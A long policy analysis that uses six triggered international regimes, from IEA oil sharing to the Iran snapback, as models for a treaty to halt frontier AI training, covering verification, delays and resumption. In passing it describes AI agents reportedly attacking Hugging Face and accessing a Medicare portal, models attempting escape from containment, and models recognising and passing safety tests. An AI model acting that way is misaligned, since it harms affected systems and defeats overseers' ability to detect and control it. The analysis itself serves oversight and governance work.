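Governments have previously accepted obligations that take effect only when triggered, to deal with oil shortages, epidemics, Iran's nuclear programme, refugees, seabed mining and overfishing. Two of these regimes use *reversed voting*, in which activation goes ahead once someone makes the required finding or complaint, unless governments vote to stop it. This makes it hard for a few reluctant governments to block the measure. But the record of the six regimes suggests that reversed voting can't make anyone start the process or make a government comply with an outcome it rejects.

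### Oil sharing

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, oil-importing countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed to share oil in the next shortage. The amended text of their 1974 treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), has a numerical trigger. If the members together lose oil supplies equal to 7% of their recent consumption, or can reasonably expect to, each must cut its consumption by 7%, and members with more than their share must supply the others. At a 12% loss, the cut rises to 10%. A separate trigger protects any single member whose consumption falls by more than 7%.

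The agency's permanent staff, the secretariat, decides whether the loss is big enough. Governments then have little time to object:

1. Within 48 hours of the finding, a committee of officials meets to check the data.
2. Within another 48 hours, the committee reports to the Governing Board, which represents every member.
3. Within another 48 hours, the Board meets.
4. The Board then has 48 hours to vote against activation. If it doesn't, members must carry out the measures within 15 days.

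The process takes at most 23 days from finding to action. Opponents need 60% of the weighted votes and at least 22 of the 29 members listed in the 2018 text to block either of the group-wide triggers. Suppose ten members want to share oil and 19 don't. The ten would probably lose an ordinary majority vote, but here the 19 are too few to block, so sharing begins. Abstaining also helps activation, because opponents need a fixed number of votes. The single-country trigger is even harder to block, because opponents need 26 of the 29 members.

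If the secretariat makes no finding, the treaty lets any member request one and, if none comes within 72 hours, take the question to the Board. But the Board then has to vote in favour of activation, so reluctant governments regain much of the blocking power that reversed voting took away.

The treaty's trigger appears never to have led to a formal activation. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions: one each in 1991, 2005 and 2011, two in 2022, and one in March 2026. These were releases of emergency stocks, for which the agency has a looser procedure. The executive director consults member governments, within 24 hours if necessary, and they agree on a response (IEA, 2013).

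The hardest test came in 2026, when a war in the Middle East that began on 28 February cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous level. On 11 March the IEA (2026) announced that its 32 members had unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels. The announcement mentions neither a formal finding by the secretariat nor compulsory sharing. Members must also keep plans ready for cutting demand, but during the crisis the IEA wrote only that they "can use" them. The evidence that the trigger stayed unused is therefore indirect, but members released stocks by unanimous agreement, whereas the trigger brings in compulsory measures unless governments block them.

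It is hard to tell whether the 7% threshold was reached. In May the agency estimated that producers had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026). World consumption is a little over 100 million barrels a day, so if members had lost their proportional share, they would have passed even the 12% threshold. But many buyers of Gulf oil are not members, and other producers replaced some of the loss. The same forecasts implied that supply would fall short of demand by only 1.78 million barrels a day over the whole year, less than 2%. This probably understates the loss, because the treaty compares supply with consumption before the crisis, and high prices had already reduced demand.

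Critics had noticed long before that an oil disruption could be very costly without setting off the International Energy Agency's (IEA) trigger. The *Oil & Gas Journal* editorial "IEA's Weakening System" argues that a buyer who loses one supplier bids for oil elsewhere, so the damage appears in the price rather than as a 7% shortage in any one country. In October 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the journal's "IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil" complained that the agency had looked for a shortage and found none. The GAO, the US government's auditor, had already warned in 1981 that data errors and the lack of a full procedure for settling price disputes raised serious questions about whether the system would work.

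A compute threshold for AI could miss the danger in the same way. The oil case also shows that a milder measure can replace the one in the treaty. After an alarming test, governments might agree on extra monitoring or a short pause for one model, and never ask for the finding that would halt all large training runs.

Even the milder measure took effect slowly. The members agreed on it eleven days after the war began, but in October about 100 million barrels, a quarter of the planned total, had yet to reach the market, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026). Each country had been free to choose its own timetable.

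### The Iran snapback

Reversed voting produced a result in the case of Iran. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The resolution ended earlier UN sanctions but included a "snapback" that could restore them.

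The Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran from new sanctions. The snapback avoided this by making the Council vote on whether to continue the relief from sanctions, so a veto would bring sanctions back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), a participant in the deal could begin the process by notifying the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. If the Council didn't adopt a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief, the old sanctions returned.

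A draft resolution of September 2025, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, sets out the steps. If no member had submitted a text within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one, so members couldn't stop the process by refusing to hold a vote. Any permanent member could then restore the sanctions by vetoing continued relief, even if the other fourteen members objected.

France, Germany and the UK started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, so the proposal failed without a veto. Russia and China then proposed a delay until 18 April 2026, which the Council rejected on 26 September (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September (Arms Control Association, *UN Security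 Council Resolutions on Iran*).

Russia and China refused to accept this, although both had voted for the snapback rule in 2015. One objection, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), was that the complaining states first had to exhaust the deal's own dispute procedure. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the European action "a clear abuse of process". It also argued that Resolution 2231 and the old sanctions had ended in October 2025, on the resolution's own timetable.

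The reversed vote overcame Russia's and China's vetoes, but it couldn't make their banks, ports and customs officers enforce the sanctions. An AI treaty would have a worse version of this problem if the United States or China rejected a finding. Sanctions can still hurt their target when some countries ignore them, but a halt to frontier training may achieve little if one of the two leading countries keeps training.

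An earlier attempt to use the snapback failed because of a dispute over who could start it. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020. It argued that it still had the right to do so because the resolution named it as a participant (United Nations, 2020). Most of the Council disagreed, and the Council's president took no further action on the complaint. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned anyway, but most other governments treated them as still lifted. An AI treaty should therefore specify whether a state that has given notice of withdrawal can still request a finding.

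The complaint against Iran also didn't need independent confirmation. If any party to an AI treaty could start a halt in this way, a country with no leading AI companies could stop training in other countries while giving up little itself. A state with leading companies would have to stop its own training too, which would discourage frivolous complaints but might also discourage honest ones.

### Emergencies that someone has to declare

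The other two regimes for sudden crises depend on someone deciding to activate them. Under the *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the affected country and an expert committee. Governments can't vote the decision down. But nothing happens if the Director-General does not act, and even after a declaration, governments are free to ignore the accompanying recommendations.

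On 22 and 23 January 2020, the World Health Organization's emergency committee met but could not agree on whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency. Some members thought it was too early to declare one, partly because the rules allowed no intermediate level of alert. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency on 30 January. In that week, confirmed cases rose from fewer than 600 to about 7,800, partly because of wider testing. The independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought he could have declared the emergency a week earlier. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments did little after the declaration.

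The WHO's delay is a worrying precedent for AI because its declaration obliged governments to do so little. An official whose finding would halt a whole industry has much more reason to wait for another meeting or another test. The WHO also depended on the country with the outbreak for evidence, as AI institutes depend on developers for theirs.

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) includes a second level, the "pandemic emergency", which governments added in 2024 for the most serious international outbreaks. The Director-General can declare this higher level only if an outbreak already qualifies as an ordinary emergency, so the change does not make the first declaration come any earlier. In the resolution that adopted the changes, WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), member states also asked for a regularly reviewed approach to assessing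 risk before such declarations.

The amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025 for every country that hadn't rejected them. An AI treaty could use the same rule to update its tests or compute threshold, so that a revision binds every party that doesn't object by a deadline. This would be much faster than ratifying every revision, but the most important country might object, as the United States did to the health amendments.

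European Union governments decide when to activate the bloc's emergency protection for refugees. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/55/EC* (2001) allows people fleeing a crisis in large numbers to receive immediate protection as a group, without individual asylum decisions. According to the European Parliament's summary, this protection begins once the Council, which represents national governments, decides by a qualified majority that there has been a "mass influx". The European Commission must propose the decision first. The directive doesn't specify how many people count as a mass influx.

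The Council did not use it for more than twenty years. More than a million people sought refuge in Europe in 2015, but governments disagreed about sharing responsibility for them. The Refugee Law Reader records an older concern that temporary protection would be a "pull factor" attracting more people. The governments that had to approve the measure would also have to provide housing, schools and medical care.

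Then Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Eight days later, the Council of the European Union activated the directive with *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/382* (2022). A dormant rule can be useful even after two decades, and having the text ready probably saved months of negotiation. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Governments broadly agreed on who was to blame, and Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa, so refusing to activate the directive would not have kept them out.

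Protection under the directive has also lasted longer than planned. The directive allows one year of protection, two automatic extensions of six months, and a further extension of up to a year, for a maximum of three years. But the Council has extended protection for Ukrainians until March 2027, five years after it began. An expiry date in an AI treaty might therefore do little to reassure companies that a halt would be short.

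### A deadline for writing rules

A state's request triggers the *two-year rule* for seabed mining, which sets a deadline for writing regulations. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining beyond national waters, but it had no rules for commercial extraction when states revised its powers in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). Under the agreement, a state whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the authority's council to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline and a company's application is waiting, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application anyway.

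Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsored a subsidiary of a Canadian mining firm, used the rule in the summer of 2021. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with the rules unfinished. The subsidiary had not yet applied, so the council didn't have to decide what "consider and provisionally approve" required. Some states argued that "consider" left them free to refuse. The council declared that commercial mining should not go ahead without rules and aimed to finish them in 2025, but its July session that year ended without an agreement. By then the Canadian firm had applied for a permit from the United States, which never joined the main treaty.

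The rule was meant to push states to agree by making failure to agree unattractive. But states that opposed mining believed they could prevent it even after the deadline, so they had little reason to hurry.

Scholefield and colleagues' plan is open to the same failure because it leaves the compute threshold for the institutes to set later. A treaty could include a default that needs no interpretation:

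> If the institutes have not agreed on a capability test within two years of the treaty's entry into force, no party may allow a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP until the institutes agree on one.

This clause would give companies and their governments a strong reason to reach agreement, but it would also give anyone who already wants a ban a reason to block agreement. If training could instead continue without limit until there is a test, the companies would have a reason to stall. Any default rewards one side for delay, and the negotiators would have to choose which side.

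### A fishery that stays shut

The central Bering Sea pollock agreement offers a model for a release condition. In the 1980s, fleets from several countries caught huge amounts of pollock in the Donut Hole, an area of international water between Russia and Alaska. The catch fell from about 1.4 million tonnes in 1989 to about 10,000 in 1992. The coastal states, Russia and the United States, then negotiated an agreement with the fishing nations of China, Japan, South Korea and Poland. *A Pollock-Fishing Agreement for the Central Bering Sea* (Dunlap 1994) presents it as a possible model for managing other fisheries on the high seas.

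Under the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources* (1994), six countries try to agree on a catch limit each year. If they can't, the limit is zero when the stock is below 1.67 million tonnes, and a table sets it when the stock is larger. A single country can therefore keep the fishery shut by refusing to agree while the stock is low, but it can't hold the limit at zero once the stock has recovered. It might still delay reopening, because the countries also have to agree unanimously on how to manage the fishing.

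One Russian and one American institution estimate the stock together. If they lack data, the convention has the American institution estimate the fish in a smaller area, and the parties treat this as 60% of the total. An estimate of 600,000 tonnes there would imply a total of one million, and the fishery would stay shut. The smaller area would need to hold about one million tonnes for the total to reach the threshold. So missing data alone can't keep the fishery shut or force it open.

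According to an archived page from NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, the stock had stayed below the threshold since the convention began. The countries were still holding annual conferences in 2023, and the fishery appears to have remained shut for three decades. Of the six regimes, this one most clearly succeeded in making parties restrict their own industries, though the fish have not come back. It also shows that a release condition can make a temporary halt nearly permanent.

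The convention allows some research in the meantime. The parties can approve *trial fishing* under an agreed plan even when the catch limit is zero. An equivalent for AI might be small training runs to study safety. A release clause on this model could read:

> Training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP may resume when two named institutes jointly find that a containment method has stopped 1,000 consecutive escape attempts by the halted model. Until then, the parties may approve smaller runs under a published research plan.

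A thousand successes would show with 95% confidence only that the model escapes in fewer than about 0.3% of attempts. To show that it escapes in fewer than one in 50,000, the institutes would need about 150,000 attempts without an escape. Even that wouldn't establish the yearly limit of 0.002% in the TIME essay, because nobody knows how many times a year a model would try to escape. Unlike fish in a survey, the model might also recognise that it is being tested.

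### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | What happens by default | Cost of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil sharing, 1974 | Measured: supply loss of 7% | IEA secretariat | Without a finding, nothing; after one, sharing starts unless a special majority blocks it | Cutting consumption by 7–10% and sharing oil | Apparently never activated |
| WHO emergency, 2005 | Judged: serious international outbreak | Director-General | No emergency | Low, since recommendations are voluntary | Declared for the coronavirus a week after the first meeting |
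| Iran snapback, 2015 | Judged: a complaint of significant non-performance | Any participant in the deal | After a complaint, sanctions return unless the Council votes to continue relief | Lost trade, with most of the cost falling on Iran | Used in 2025; Russia and China rejected it |
| EU temporary protection, 2001 | Judged: "mass influx" | National governments, on the Commission's proposal | No group protection | Housing, schools and medical care | Unused until March 2022 |
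| Seabed two-year rule, 1994 | Measured: two years after a request | Any state sponsoring a would-be miner | The council must consider and provisionally approve a waiting application | Accepting mining before the rules are finished | Deadline missed in 2023 |
| Bering Sea pollock, 1994 | Measured: stock below 1.67 million tonnes | One Russian and one American institution | Fishing stays shut | Giving up a fishery that had collapsed | Apparently shut ever since |

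A trigger's success depended more on whether the restriction applied while the parties argued than on whether the text gave a number. Oil sharing and the pollock convention both set a numerical threshold. Governments could respond to an oil shortage without anyone ruling on whether it had reached 7%, but the pollock fishery can't reopen until its stock passes the threshold or all six countries agree to a catch.

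The automatic procedures were sometimes slower. EU governments took eight days to act over Ukraine without reversed voting, because they wanted to act, while the snapback's fixed timetable took about a month. Reversed voting is more useful when some governments don't want to act, which is more likely with an expensive halt to AI training.

An AI treaty could copy the oil treaty's reversed vote and short deadlines while closing the gap that lets the secretariat stay silent:

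> Any party may ask the institutes for a finding. If they give none within seven days, all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP stop until they do. A finding of danger starts the halt unless two-thirds of the parties vote against it.

Under this clause, an institute couldn't prevent a halt by avoiding the question. But any party could temporarily stop everyone's large runs by asking when the institutes couldn't answer quickly. Limiting each party to one request a year would reduce this abuse, but a state with real evidence might then be unable to use it. The clause should also exclude parties that host no large training runs from the two-thirds count, since they could otherwise outvote the states whose companies would have to stop. But if that leaves only two or three states, each would have something close to a veto.

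### What rivals had to give up

None of the six regimes required rival powers to give up a technology that might let one dominate the other. The oil treaty's members were mostly allies, and each could expect to need help one day. The GAO found that the United States would have to divert oil to other members in most disruptions, but would gain from sharing if exporters boycotted it again, as in 1973. A country that leads in AI has less reason to expect a similar benefit from a halt, unless it believes the danger is real.

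Earlier regimes also required smaller sacrifices. Oil sharing required a 7% or 10% cut, whereas an AI halt would stop all frontier training. The fishing nations gave up a catch that had nearly vanished, but AI companies would have to stop when their newest models were the most capable and probably the most profitable. Cheating could also do more harm than it did in fishing, where a fleet could catch some extra fish, because a state that secretly kept training might gain a lead its rivals could never close, or might lose control of a system that would harm them all.

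Timing is another difference. An oil shortage gets more expensive if governments react late, but they can still release stocks the following month. A late finding on AI could come after people have lost any chance to regain control. Evidence of AI risk is also less public than evidence of the earlier crises, when everyone could see that tankers had stopped passing through Hormuz and that Ukrainians were crossing the border.

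An AI halt has one advantage over agreements on oil or high-seas fishing, which is that only a few countries can currently train the most capable models, so it would need far fewer governments than a worldwide agreement. If the United States and China both believed that the next training run might escape control, each would have a selfish reason to stop as well as a reason to want the other to stop. If one of them didn't believe it, a voting rule could do little, as the snapback shows. The nuclear test ban is closer to what rivals would have to accept in an AI halt, but it has never entered into force.

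## What would have to stop, and how fast

The treaty proposed in TIME would halt "potentially unsafe training" in the signatories' territory if AI came too close to loss of control. That wording covers only some of the work that makes AI more capable. Negotiators would need to settle the doubtful cases beforehand, because a company facing a halt would interpret any ambiguity in its own favour. They would also need to estimate how long a halt would take to come into effect, since AI would keep improving in the meantime.

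### What counts as training

Any halt would clearly cover *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.

Reinforcement learning is training too, but a threshold for single runs could fail to cover it. Suppose a company in Arden has a finished model that took 10²⁶ FLOP and gives it another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The new run is below the 10²⁵ limit, though it could add the abilities the institutes fear. A safer rule would count all the computation a model has received and forbid further training once the total passes the limit. But this would also stop a hospital from adapting a large model to its records, or a developer from training its model to refuse requests from hackers, so the treaty would need a quick way to approve such work.

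The essay's wording doesn't cover using a finished model for AI research inside the company, because that isn't training. This is probably the most serious gap. A company could stop every training run and still use thousands of copies of its best model to design the next one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, pausing improvements to frontier models, including unreleased ones. One way to enforce this would be to require companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. A company could still sell that service to a friendly start-up and have it do the research, so inspectors would have to monitor some customers too.

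The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a milder measure. Once automated AI research passes a threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources to serving customers or making further automation safer. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives example caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training an AI system and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. The speed cap equals the combined speed of 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples. It applies whatever the system is doing, which makes it easier to check, but a lot of automated research could continue below it.

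Existing models need a separate rule, because halting new training does nothing about a dangerous model that has already been trained. If the finding rests on one model's behaviour, that model should be taken offline and its weights moved to secure storage, where investigators can still study them. Nobody can recall published weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse.

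Algorithm research is the hardest activity to include, because much of it consists of small experiments or thinking at a whiteboard. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check such limits. They could review the data that developers train on, or have software scan people's exchanges with AI models for signs of forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. It would also expose ordinary customers' conversations, and safety research can look much like forbidden research.

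A workable duty would probably leave human research alone:

> From the date of the finding, no party may allow further training of any model whose total training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, or the use of such a model for AI research. The model that led to the finding goes offline. The deciding authority may approve safety work.

| Activity | Does "potentially unsafe training" cover it? | Under the draft clause |
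|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of a frontier model | Yes | Stops |
| Reinforcement learning on a frontier model | Yes, though a limit on single runs may miss it | Stops, except approved safety training |
| Internal use of a finished model for AI research | No | Stops, except approved safety work |
| Copies already trained | No | Only the model behind the finding goes offline |
| Algorithm research by people | No | Continues |

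### What keeps improving if only large runs stop

A narrower halt, covering only large training runs, would be less disruptive than it sounds. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) expected existing models to remain available to customers during a pause, and one foresaw no "material slowdown" in the industry's growth.

Much technical progress would continue during a halt. Developers could give finished models better tools and more computation for each answer, and use a large model's outputs to train small ones cheaply. Researchers would find better algorithms, and factories would deliver more chips. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year while a company's stock of chips doubles. After two years, the company would have four times as many chips, and each would achieve four times as much, so a training run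 of the same length could use 16 times the effective computation. Lifting the halt would bring a sudden jump in ability, which is the hardest case for any trigger.

The growing stock of chips also makes cheating easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other side has less time to respond. Cooperation can last while each country's gain from it covers the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating. In one example, this holds through month 18.9. The number depends on the example's assumptions, but it suggests that a halt that doesn't limit chip production may not last two years.

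### From warning to verified halt

Seven things have to happen between the first sign of danger and a halt the parties can trust. The durations below are invented, with one set for a well-prepared treaty and one for a badly prepared one.

| Step | What happens | Days if prepared | Days if unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A test or an alert reveals the problem | 7 | 60 |
| Confirmation | Other institutes repeat the tests | 7 | 30 |
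| Formal finding | The deciding authority votes | 2 | 14 |
| Notice to states | The authority informs every party | 1 | 2 |
| Domestic order | Each government orders its companies to stop | 2 | 30 |
| Shutdown | The companies stop their runs | 1 | 14 |
| Inspection | Inspectors confirm that the runs have stopped | 10 | 30 |
| Total | | 30 | 180 |

Engineers can stop a training run in minutes. Nearly all the delay comes from people noticing the risk, agreeing to halt and giving the orders. A state that complies stops making progress when it shuts down its training runs, but its rivals don't know it has stopped until inspectors report.

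*Coordinated Pausing*, the scheme for developers, puts the pause before any analysis of what went wrong. A developer whose model fails a test pauses at once and notifies the others, who pause related work. A treaty could likewise stop the suspect model on the first alarm and leave the general halt until the formal finding. A false alarm would then delay only one company, by a few weeks.

An otherwise good treaty could stall at the domestic shutdown order, because the treaty binds governments and a company can challenge the order in court. In the United States, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would create an emergency shutdown authority, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, a commentary he wrote before studying the full bill. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would enforce it. Mowshowitz points out that if that official has no interest in enforcement, nobody else can step in, because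 the bill also overrides the states. A treaty could require each party to pass its shutdown law and test it on a practice order before the treaty enters into force.

### How far below the danger the trigger must lie

The trigger must lie below the danger level by the progress expected during the whole delay. If AI's abilities double every *T* months and the chain takes *D* months, then

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(*D*/*T*).

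One measure of AI's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic says this length doubles about every four months, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also reports this figure. At that rate, if training halts six months after the treaty is triggered, the length grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, during the delay. If loss of control became possible once AI could do tasks of 160 hours, a month's work, the treaty would have to be triggered at about 57 hours. With a delay of one month, it could be triggered at about 135 hours.

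Other estimates of the doubling time are longer. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. Progress could speed up if AI takes over more of the research, so the table includes a two-month doubling time as a bad case.

| Delay | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
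|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 64-fold | 8-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.3-fold |

The margin needed depends only on the ratio of delay to doubling time. If research speeds up so that the doubling time falls from four months to two, the parties have to halve their delay to keep the same margin. A trigger set at half the danger level leaves exactly one doubling time for the whole chain, or four months on Anthropic's figure.

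Nobody knows the danger level, and task length is only a rough measure of the ability to escape control. The formula also assumes smooth growth, so it doesn't protect against a jump like the one in Belmar. Parties that take these doubts seriously would set the trigger even lower.

Besides causing false alarms, a very low trigger can start a pause too early. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause by a developer or country with a limited lead. The pause must begin before the risk exceeds a set limit, last long enough to make resumed development safe, and end before the lead runs out. In one example, only a pause starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 meets all the conditions. If it starts earlier, researchers presumably learn too little during the pause to keep later development below the limit. A treaty that also stops rivals allows a longer pause before the lead runs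 out, so an early halt should be less of a problem, as long as the rivals really stop.

### How long it took in 2026

An attack in July 2026 gives some idea of *D*. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible. At a four-month doubling time, AI advances by about 5% in nine days, which would hardly matter.

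But nine days is the most favorable count. One of OpenAI's teams had seen the first warning signs in late May, about eight weeks earlier. METR's independent account appeared on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. An authority that waited for this kind of confirmation before voting would have lost a month and a half, during which capability would have grown by about 30%.

The Australian case was slower. An OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. That delay corresponds to an advance of about 60% and covers only detection and notice, so most of the steps toward a halt would still have remained. A duty to report incidents to the deciding authority within, say, 72 hours of discovery would shorten the delay more easily than anything governments could do later, but it wouldn't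 help with incidents that developers fail to discover.

### The American order of June 2026

A government can act faster than this when it has the power and wants to use it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, according to *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an opinion piece from the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The company probably had no reliable way to separate foreign users from American ones.

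The order came within about three weeks of Anthropic publishing its safety report on the two models on 9 June. The suspension lasted several weeks and was over by 29 July, when Fortune described it. The United States did not need a treaty or a new law to take a leading company's best models offline.

The order is a weak precedent for a halt, though. Its export controls stopped people from using two finished models, but would not by themselves have kept Anthropic from training the next one. The order also applied to only one company. Anthropic noted that the vulnerability behind it could already be reproduced in rival systems, so the danger, whatever its size, remained in those systems. Fortune says the administration spent those two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few rules or transparency. A foreign government could not have told what Anthropic needed to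 show to get the controls lifted, or whether a less favoured company would have been treated the same way.

### What has to exist before the trigger

Shutdown orders are of little use to rivals who can't check them, and building a way to check them takes much longer than any tolerable delay. If the parties began only after the finding, a system that takes a year to set up would allow an eightfold advance at Anthropic's doubling time. Fist and colleagues likewise say their own, milder plan will be impossible without preparation now.

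The first requirement is a register of chips. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for chip makers and sellers to report every transfer, and for each chip to carry a physical identifier that an international registry can track. Without a register, inspectors who find 80,000 chips at a site can't tell whether 20,000 more are missing. New chips are relatively easy to track because very few factories make them. *The Closing Window* describes chips already sold and distributed as considerably harder to track, which is a reason to start the register early.

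For data centres, Scholefield and colleagues draw their assessment of satellite searches, energy monitoring and inspections from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024). They point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which may inspect a site when one member suspects another of cheating. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes going further by placing inspectors inside laboratories and data centres, where they could question staff and examine hardware. The inspectors might also direct a company's own AI agents to search its records, though it would be odd to rely on those agents after a finding of loss-of-control risk.

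Inspectors then have to confirm that the chips in a known data centre are serving customers and not training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out three methods, at least one of which would have to work very well:

- The chips keep proving that they are doing declared work, or that declared data fills their memory, so that less than 5% of their computation is unaccounted for.
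- The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, which disrupts training because a model in training has to keep its latest weights.
- Inspectors recompute the chips' outputs and compare the results, until less than 0.01% of the capacity for sending hidden data remains.

To its author's knowledge, nobody has built a prototype that meets any of these standards.

A blunter tool might be ready sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes *offline licensing*, in which a chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. Existing chips might be able to support this within a year if they have some fairly common security features, which Nvidia's H100 appears to have. Attackers might defeat the lock, but they might need expensive equipment and would struggle to do it reliably on thousands of chips. If licences ran for 30 days, a halt would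 take effect within 30 days even if a government was slow to issue the domestic order. Offline licensing would also turn off the chips that serve customers, and it would give whoever issues the licences enormous power over the industry.

*AI breakout time* applies an idea from the Iran nuclear deal: breakout time, or how long a state would need to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to cheat. Inspections must be frequent enough to catch the cheating before then. For a halt on training, breakout time depends heavily on what the companies had saved. A company starting from nothing might need half a year, while one that stopped on day 95 of a 100-day run and kept a copy of the partly trained model would need five days. The treaty should therefore put such copies under seal, with keys that no single government holds.

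### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 a team of 26 researchers published a plan for a *hardwired pause*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which can run an approved model but lack operations that training needs. Two co-authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years. Governments would register and monitor the existing chips until the new ones replaced them. Another co-author, Krueger, who campaigns for an immediate moratorium, says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that the team's analysis suggests authorities could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips.

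The case for the plan is that few companies can make advanced chips and a frontier model takes many of them. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Three of the co-authors write in Mint that each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that its mirrors come from a single German company. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. He adds that chip purchases leave extensive records, because businesses want the tax deduction.

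Inspectors can't examine a model as they would a reactor, since data, algorithms and talent are spread across the world, as the opinion piece from the Australian Institute of International Affairs objects. But under the plan they would inspect hardware, and training Astra's successor takes a lot of it. That could change as algorithms improve. Suppose the world had 20 million comparable chips and one government hid the missing 0.1%. Those 20,000 chips would need 20 to 30 months to repeat Astra's training. If better algorithms halved the computation needed every year, two years later the same chips could do it in five to eight months. *Is a pause enforceable*, which presents a paper on catching hidden chips, asks whether every such policy has a breakdown point, a size of training run below which nobody can enforce it. According to the article in Mint, the length of its proposed pause also depends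 on how fast training becomes more efficient.

Inference-only chips don't yet exist in the form the plan needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as moderately feasible within one to four years, and warns that people could adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. Holliday correctly says that inference-only chips would prevent AI from improving itself by training new models, but they would leave a gap in the halt because an approved model running on them could still help with algorithm research.

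This plan is hard to combine with a conditional treaty. It assumes that the United States and China both already want to pause, whereas a conditional treaty lets training continue until loss-of-control risk is found, and companies will want training chips until then. The most efficient inference-only chips have a single model built into them, and the Mint article notes that their appeal is limited while new frontier models keep replacing old ones. There would therefore be little demand for these chips before the finding, and factories might need years to switch to making them afterward. The parties could pay for designs and a first production line before a halt is triggered, but they would still depend on the register and the inspectors for the first years of the halt.

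### Deciding when training may resume

OpenAI paused the training of new models after the July attack and had resumed by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times. The company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Under a treaty, the decision to resume should depend on evidence that other parties can check, and the threshold can be the same one that justified the halt. If the parties halt when the probability of danger exceeds 1%, they should resume once it falls below 1%.

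In the earlier example, the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and the probability of danger after an alarm was about 15%. One clean result on a new, independent test of the same quality would lower it to 1.9%, which is still too high. A second would lower it to 0.2%, and the parties could resume training. To get below the essay's limit of 0.002%, they would need five clean results in a row. Tests that share a flaw provide much less evidence, and a model that recognises tests could pass all five, so the developer should also have to show what it changed and why the change works.

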